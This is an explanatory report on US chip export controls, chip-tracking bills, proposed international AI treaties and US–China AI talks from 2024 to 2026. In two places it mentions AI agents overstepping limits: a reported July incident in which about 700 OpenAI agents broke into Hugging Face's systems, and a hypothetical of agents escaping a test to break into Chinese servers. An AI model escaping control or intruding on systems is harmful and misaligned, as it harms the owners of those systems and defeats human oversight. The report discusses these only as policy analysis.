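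The chip industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory three weeks later, which supports Foster's account.

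Supporters present tracking as an alternative to refusing sales. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a group that lobbies on AI safety, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports, because without them it must either block many honest buyers or accept a lot of smuggling. If that is right, tracking would ease the kind of dispute with friendly countries that sank the Diffusion Rule.

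The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) carried a report in July 2026 that the Senate's version of the act would include the bill. Congress was still negotiating the final text in mid-November and expected to release it in December.

### China summons Nvidia over the H20

The Chinese government objected to tracking long before Congress had voted on it. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of hidden "backdoors" in its H20 chip and hand over documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

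Two weeks later Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China. The devices were not part of Nvidia's chip designs, but the news made the suspicion look less far-fetched.

Beijing also had commercial reasons to obstruct the H20, which competed with Huawei's chips, so the summons may have been an excuse. Even so, the American bill made that excuse possible, and Beijing could use it again against a better chip. The bill covers exports to any foreign country, so the H200s that Nvidia may now sell to China would also need a security mechanism.

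The bill's supporters think they have addressed this fear, and the CAIS Action Fund writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. But the clause the Fund quotes only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and a Chinese buyer would have to trust that none had.

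### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Two detailed proposals would put chip tracking at the centre of a treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would build on existing export controls, opening them to any country that regulates AI well. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs and check countries' compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the standards could buy them again.

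The agreement needs few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential stages of production. Belfield would build it in four steps:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry that records each transfer from factory to disposal. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
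2. Each holder becomes responsible for its chips, and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder answers for it.
3. New chips carry hardware that can verify their location, limit their connections to other chips or allow remote enforcement.
4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the International AI Agency.

A country would find it hard to cheat on the exchange by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country that broke its promises would soon fall behind. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so it would not affect phones and ordinary computers.

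Belfield expected resentment from large buyers without their own AI safety rules, and named the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The United States later sold them chips without asking for such rules. That makes the proposal harder to carry out, because a country that already gets chips by promising security and investment has little reason to accept safety inspections as well.

Some of Belfield's other assumptions also look weaker now. In 2024 Belfield judged smuggling to be relatively small and a Chinese supply chain to be years if not decades away. Later estimates of smuggling and of Huawei's output make both judgements look too confident. Belfield also expected the American controls to last because both parties supported them, but a Republican president has since approved H200 exports to China.

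China would probably stay outside the agreement at first. Belfield argues that the agreement would treat China better than the 2024 controls did, because it would offer a way to earn access to chips. Chinese officials might object that the countries judging China's compliance would also be trying to stay ahead of it.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that gives China a central role. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if built with current methods. The treaty would stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would form its first executive council, and each could veto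 the decisions of its technical body. Other countries would join later.

The draft limits the total number of calculations in a training run:

| Calculations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and would have been illegal.

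To enforce these limits, the draft would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed do about 7.9 × 10¹⁵. They would take about 15 days to reach 10²² calculations and four years to reach 10²⁴. The threshold is this low so that someone with a smaller hidden cluster, who could easily break the monitoring rule, could hardly complete a banned run.

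At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips. Both governments would also use satellites, electricity records, informers and their own intelligence services to look for hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

Counting chips would not be enough for long. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient, and inspectors would interview the researchers. This would be the most intrusive part of the treaty, and the ban could also cover safety research that happens to make models more efficient.

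Export controls would remain, but both governments would aim them at countries outside the treaty. China, now the main target of these controls, would help enforce them. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government has the will to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures.

### The nuclear bargain

Both proposals borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament. Article III forbids parties to supply nuclear material or processing equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards.

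| | NPT | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who joins** | Almost every country | Chip-producing allies, then importers | The United States and China, then everyone |
| **What inspectors count** | Nuclear material | Advanced chips | Chips and training calculations |
| **Who inspects** | The IAEA | A new AI agency | A new technical body, alongside national intelligence services |
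| **What members get** | Peaceful nuclear technology | Advanced chips | Supervised use of AI, and assurance that others have stopped |

The NPT shows that countries will accept inspectors in exchange for a technology they want. It also shows how slowly such a system grows. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues consider that record inadequate for superintelligence, where they think a single failure could be fatal.

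The NPT's compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the treaty's five nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. An AI agreement modelled on the NPT would send inspectors to data centres in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh but might leave out those in Texas, where the most capable and possibly most dangerous models are more likely to come from. Belfield's proposal avoids this by requiring members to regulate their own developers, and the 2025 draft avoids it by treating the United States and China alike. American measures so far have treated countries unequally, as the NPT does, but without promises like those the NPT makes to countries without nuclear weapons.

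### Do controls supply the inspectors or drive away the inspected?

The argument for building a treaty on export controls is that the controls have already produced much of what a treaty would need. Exporters keep records of who bought which chips. The H200 rule requires laboratory tests and checks on remote users, and Nvidia's foreign neoclouds must now prove where their chips are. The 2025 draft treaty also defines its limit of 16 H100s in TPP, the measure that BIS created for its chip rules. Without the controls, nobody would have had much reason to develop these records, checks and measures.

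However, all the information goes to the American government and its suppliers, and China has no way to check on American chips in return. Its summons to Nvidia shows that it distrusts hardware that might send information to Washington. It has also told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, which Nvidia's tools do not cover and which would be missing from any registry that started with Belfield's six companies. An agreement that limited China's computing power would have to count those chips as well.

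Export controls can provide a basis for verified limits on Gulf companies and foreign cloud providers, which depend on American chips and accept monitoring to get them. China, whose participation matters most to an agreement, has the strongest reasons to refuse monitoring. A chip registry among allies would still make smuggling harder, but it would only improve the enforcement of export controls and would not yet amount to cooperation with China.

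The chip features that a treaty needs are also the ones that worry buyers most. Belfield's third step includes remote enforcement, which is close to what the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of hiding. Ansari notes that the H100 already contains counters that record calculations, memory use and power. Engineers built them for debugging, and software can access them, so a determined owner could probably falsify the readings. This makes the counters too unreliable for a treaty, but a suspicious government would still wonder what else the chip records.

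More trustworthy designs may be possible. Ansari describes one that puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure. Its inventors recommend basing it on published designs, which Chinese and American engineers could both study, although they would still have to confirm that the factory had followed them. Ansari also argues that inspectors only need to be able to see whether someone has opened the enclosure, as with the IAEA's seals, so it need not be unbreakable.

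Huawei paid for a centre in Britain to inspect its equipment, and the British government oversaw the inspections. A similar centre in China for Nvidia chips could answer the Chinese regulator's questions about backdoors. But American export controls cover the technology of advanced chips, so Nvidia would probably need a licence to give Chinese inspectors the information they need.

A tamper-proof counter may also come too late. If work on it began now, it would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034, according to the timetable Ansari cites. By then, China may no longer need the chips that carry it.

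## US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

For any agreement on chips or on limits to AI to work, the American and Chinese governments would have to discuss AI regularly, and so far they have done so only occasionally. Their officials met once in 2024, their presidents issued a one-sentence statement on nuclear weapons that November, and AI was then off the agenda until 2026. The United States changed its chip rules several times in those years, so comparing the dates of those changes with the dates of the talks gives a rough test of whether tighter controls stop them.

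On 17 October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip export controls by closing the gaps in its first rule. Two weeks later China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain. In mid-November, about a month after the rule change, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would talk about AI.

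### Geneva: one meeting and no second round

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. According to the Chinese account, officials also attended from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and from the US Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls.

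American officials had said beforehand their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation raised them anyway, and in its account the foreign ministry protested against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The White House said its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides announced no agreement.

The Chinese delegation had new reasons to complain about US trade restrictions. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars.

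MacCarthy and Schonander blame the delegations instead. They say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. China's science and industry ministries also took part, which makes the contrast less sharp. The chip dispute may also have shaped China's choice of delegation. If Chinese leaders saw the talks as part of a wider argument about American restrictions, they had good reason to put a diplomat in charge.

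Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, and the Chinese account of the visit referred to a second round of talks on AI, to be held at a suitable time. That round never took place under Biden, and neither government publicly explained why.

Other cooperation on AI continued that summer. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping poorer countries develop AI. China had co-sponsored an American resolution in March. Both resolutions were non-binding and easy to support, but China's willingness to accept American support suggests that it was not refusing all cooperation on AI because of chip controls.

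### Lima: human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022, so China's agreement was new.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his policy conditional on the other's. Each government thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and their diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement was therefore easy to agree on, but it included no way to check whether either side was following it.

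At the same meeting, Xi criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for tight export controls on a few technologies. Five days earlier, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had followed American orders to stop supplying some advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Xi agreed to the nuclear statement despite his objections to the controls.

BIS issued its next large package of chip rules on 2 December, about two weeks after the meeting. The presidents might have found it harder to agree if the rules had come first, although later events in Shenzhen suggest otherwise.

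### The gap in 2025

President Trump took office in January 2025, and the two governments held no publicly known official talks devoted to AI that year. At a summit in Paris in February, China signed a declaration on AI that the United States did not sign. Vice President JD Vance said there that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

The United States both tightened and loosened its controls during the year, first on the H20 chip and then on affiliates of listed companies. These controls did not make it impossible for officials to meet. American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur between May and October, and made concessions on export controls.

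The gap therefore seems to have had more to do with what the new administration wanted to discuss. Chinese officials still showed some interest in AI, listing it in their account of the October meeting in Busan among several fields with good prospects for cooperation.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between governments. MacCarthy and Schonander report both statements, neither of which linked the dialogue to export controls. The most recent big change to the chip rules, in January, had loosened them by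 opening the way for sales of Nvidia's H200.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) explains that the presidents had not formally established the dialogue. Relations over AI got worse in the four months before the next step. The American distillation accusations of 8 September included the claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. China called the accusations groundless. The next day, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

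Bessent nevertheless met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent announced afterwards that the AI dialogue was in place and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the New York discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

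Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, American officials had announced the incident line before the presidents sat down, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published separate accounts instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They agree on the dialogue and on a channel for incidents, but differ in small ways:

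- The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said that the presidents had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese account used "AI".
- The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese account promised one "in November 2026".

The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. They appear to have left technology restrictions, along with tariffs and rare earths, for the next round of negotiations, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

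### Shenzhen: three days after a new chip rule

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between two different systems.

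On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. The rule took effect three days later, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. MacCarthy quotes a Bloomberg columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, who thought the scandal had ended "already faint hopes" for AI safety talks.

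Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and did discuss AI. The public accounts of what they agreed do not quite match:

- **Trump** told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- **Bessent** said the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.
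- **The Chinese account** had Xi calling for more communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did not mention military decisions, or chips.

Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly established than the Lima statement, which both governments reported in nearly the same words. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It could require an officer to approve every strike, or only to approve the plan under which a machine chooses its targets. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had refused to let Anthropic rule out the use of its model in lethal autonomous warfare, which suggests that the US government would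 prefer the looser meaning.

### Did the talks stall when controls tightened?

| Talks | Who led them | Result on AI | Export controls in the talks | Nearest changes in US controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Chhabra and Center, Yang Tao | No agreement announced | China protested | Huawei licences revoked, 7 May |
| Lima, 16 Nov 2024 | Biden, Xi | Human control over nuclear use | Xi criticised them | TSMC supplies stopped, 11 Nov; new chip rules, 2 Dec |
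| None known in 2025 | | | Bargained over in trade talks | H20 stopped in April, allowed in July; affiliates rule issued in Sept, suspended in Nov |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump, Xi | Plan for a dialogue | Not linked to the dialogue | H200 rule loosened, Jan |
| New York and Washington, 20–25 Sept 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng, then Trump and Xi | Dialogue and incident line | Apparently put off | Letter on Anthropic's models, June, withdrawn after 18 days |
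| Shenzhen, 19 Nov 2026 | Trump, Xi | Undefined "guardrails"; human control | No breakthrough | Remote-access rule, announced 16 Nov |

The AI talks began with an agreement reached four weeks after the October 2023 rule, and the Geneva, Lima and Shenzhen meetings all went ahead within about a week of a new restriction. These dates do not support the simple claim that tighter controls stop AI talks.

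But most of these meetings were summits, which are a poor test of whether export controls disrupt talks. Governments plan summits months ahead, and cancelling one is embarrassing. In Shenzhen, Xi was also hosting leaders from around the Pacific for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. He would have turned Trump away over a rule issued three days earlier only if it had angered him a great deal.

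Meetings between officials are a better test because a government can quietly let them lapse, and their record is less encouraging. The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden. MacCarthy wrote on 13 November 2026 that technical discussions would take place before the Shenzhen summit. As of early December there was no public sign that they had, although officials may have met without announcing it. If they did not meet, possible reasons include the remote-access rule, the Huang scandal and a lack of time.

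There is fairly good evidence that export controls hindered the Geneva talks, because the Chinese government said it had used the meeting to protest against the controls, which left less time for discussing model testing. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks did not mention chips. Chinese officials had either decided to keep the subjects apart or saved their complaint for a less public occasion. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' view that the new chip curbs could still test the improvement in relations.

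### Taiwan, elections and Mythos

Disputes over Taiwan have a clearer record of stopping US–China talks than chip controls do. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China broke off several military channels and suspended talks on climate change. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. This was two months after the Geneva talks on AI, so the same dispute could have delayed a second round, though China did not say that it had.

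According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, which suggests that he was fairly content with American policy. Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. This exchange may help explain why the new chip rule did so little damage, since a rule issued during a quarrel over Taiwan might have had a much larger effect.

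The change of president explains the 2025 gap in talks better than any control does, but not why an administration that had dismissed AI safety in Paris took it up in Beijing 15 months later. MacCarthy and Schonander say the turning point was Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, five weeks before the presidents met.

The Beijing summit was planned before that announcement, so Mythos was not the reason for it, but Mythos probably helped put AI on the agenda. Concern grew again after about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and by September prominent figures in technology and politics were calling for stricter regulation. The United States, whose companies had built the models causing the alarm, proposed the incident line.

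Supporters of export controls could argue that the controls helped bring this about. American developers had far more computing power than Chinese ones, partly because of the controls, and that may have helped an American company build Mythos first. On this view, China agreed to talks because it had fallen behind, which would fit both McGuire's argument for leverage and Lizzi Lee's account of Chinese officials' fear of American cyber tools. But China agreed only to talk, and Xi had already accepted AI talks in 2023, before any model like Mythos existed. Nothing made public in 2026 shows China accepting a limit on its models that it had previously refused.

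### Does the incident line work?

As of early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to the line, but neither had publicly shown that it was operating. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The accounts of the summit did not give these details either.

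Suppose AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and began breaking into Chinese servers. For the line to help, several things would have to happen quickly:

1. The company notices and tells the US government.
2. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. Someone in Washington reaches a Chinese official who has the authority to act.
4. The message contains enough technical detail for China to recognise the agents and block them.
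5. China believes that the attack was an accident.

The last step matters most for avoiding a conflict, because a break-in by escaped AI agents could look like a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures would help both sides establish the facts and each other's intentions. He added that the line requires the two governments to accept that they share weaknesses, but not to trust each other first.

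The first step depends on companies, but Lim and Kok point out that the plan does not yet involve them. In the Hugging Face case, the developer and the victim were both private companies. Unless each government requires its developers to report such accidents promptly, officials may have nothing to share over the line.

Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have been unreliable. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In both cases, Chinese officials' unwillingness to answer was a bigger problem than the equipment. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the two sides could easily set up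 the AI line but doubts they will use it well.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which listed events that each side had to report to the other immediately, such as an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI line has no such published list. The two governments could write one without changing their export controls, so the controls cannot be the main reason it is missing.

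### Two groups of countries

The two governments talked only occasionally, while other countries built more regular cooperation, mostly with only one of the two. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They share research and jointly test AI models. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name.

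Export controls probably did not decide the network's membership. Kenya and Singapore were members, but two months later the AI Diffusion Rule left both out of its group of close partners. China also had no obvious institute to send in 2024. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is an alliance of existing universities and laboratories that introduced itself abroad in February 2025. Still, the founders were mostly American allies, and the American institute and the bureau that writes the chip controls are both in the Commerce Department, so a Chinese laboratory might hesitate to show its models to that department.

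Controls have since made it harder to bring China in. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, signed international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI and Google. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to the new Chinese association and had helped bring Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss "red lines" for AI. BIS accused both of helping China's military. It may have had good evidence, but an American institute that wanted to test models jointly with either of them would now have to check whether each piece of software or technical advice it shared needed a licence.

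In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He warned in his speech that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed short supplies of chips among the obstacles. American controls therefore became part of the case for joining. In mid-July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander still described the organisation as a proposal. They want work on it, and on the idea of an American-led coalition on AI rules, to proceed separately from the bilateral talks.

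Such an organisation might attract the same countries as an older Chinese initiative. In December 2024 China and Zambia set up a group at the United Nations to help countries develop AI, and representatives of more than 80 countries came to its first meeting. Many of these countries want access to models, training and computing power more than tests for dangerous abilities. China can offer them open-weight models, and its case is stronger when Washington restricts chips or, as in June 2026, cuts off foreign users from American models.

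The two groups would probably have formed even without chip controls, because their members have different alliances, incomes and goals for AI. The Entity List makes joint testing between the groups harder, and chip shortages give China a complaint that other countries share.

### Former officials on linking the subjects

Some former American officials who want tighter controls do not think they harm safety talks. Chris McGuire, who wants controls and safety talks kept separate, continued to press for restrictions as the talks approached. In November 2026 he called for a ban on renting Chinese companies the chips they could not buy, and the administration then did something close to that. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, wanted a "complete ban" on selling China advanced semiconductors, according to MacCarthy.

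At the Paris summit in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said that worsening US–China relations were damaging joint work on AI risks just as the science was advancing quickly. She had argued for such work for years, including in a December 2020 essay with John Allen, a retired American general. In her view, governments cannot treat the rivalry as separate from this work, because it affects whether scientists on the two sides can work together at all.

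In 2026 the two governments kept the subjects apart in their statements but assigned them to the same officials. Bessent leads the American side of both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue, and BIS credited his department with helping to write the remote-access rule. He Lifeng has a similar dual role in China. This arrangement has an advantage over the Geneva talks because both men have real authority and meet often. It also makes it easy for either side to raise a complaint about chips in a discussion of safety, or to offer progress on one in exchange for a concession on the other.

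The AI dialogue now also depends on the trade talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue has no publicly known schedule or staff of its own to keep it going if the negotiators fail to extend the truce and stop meeting.
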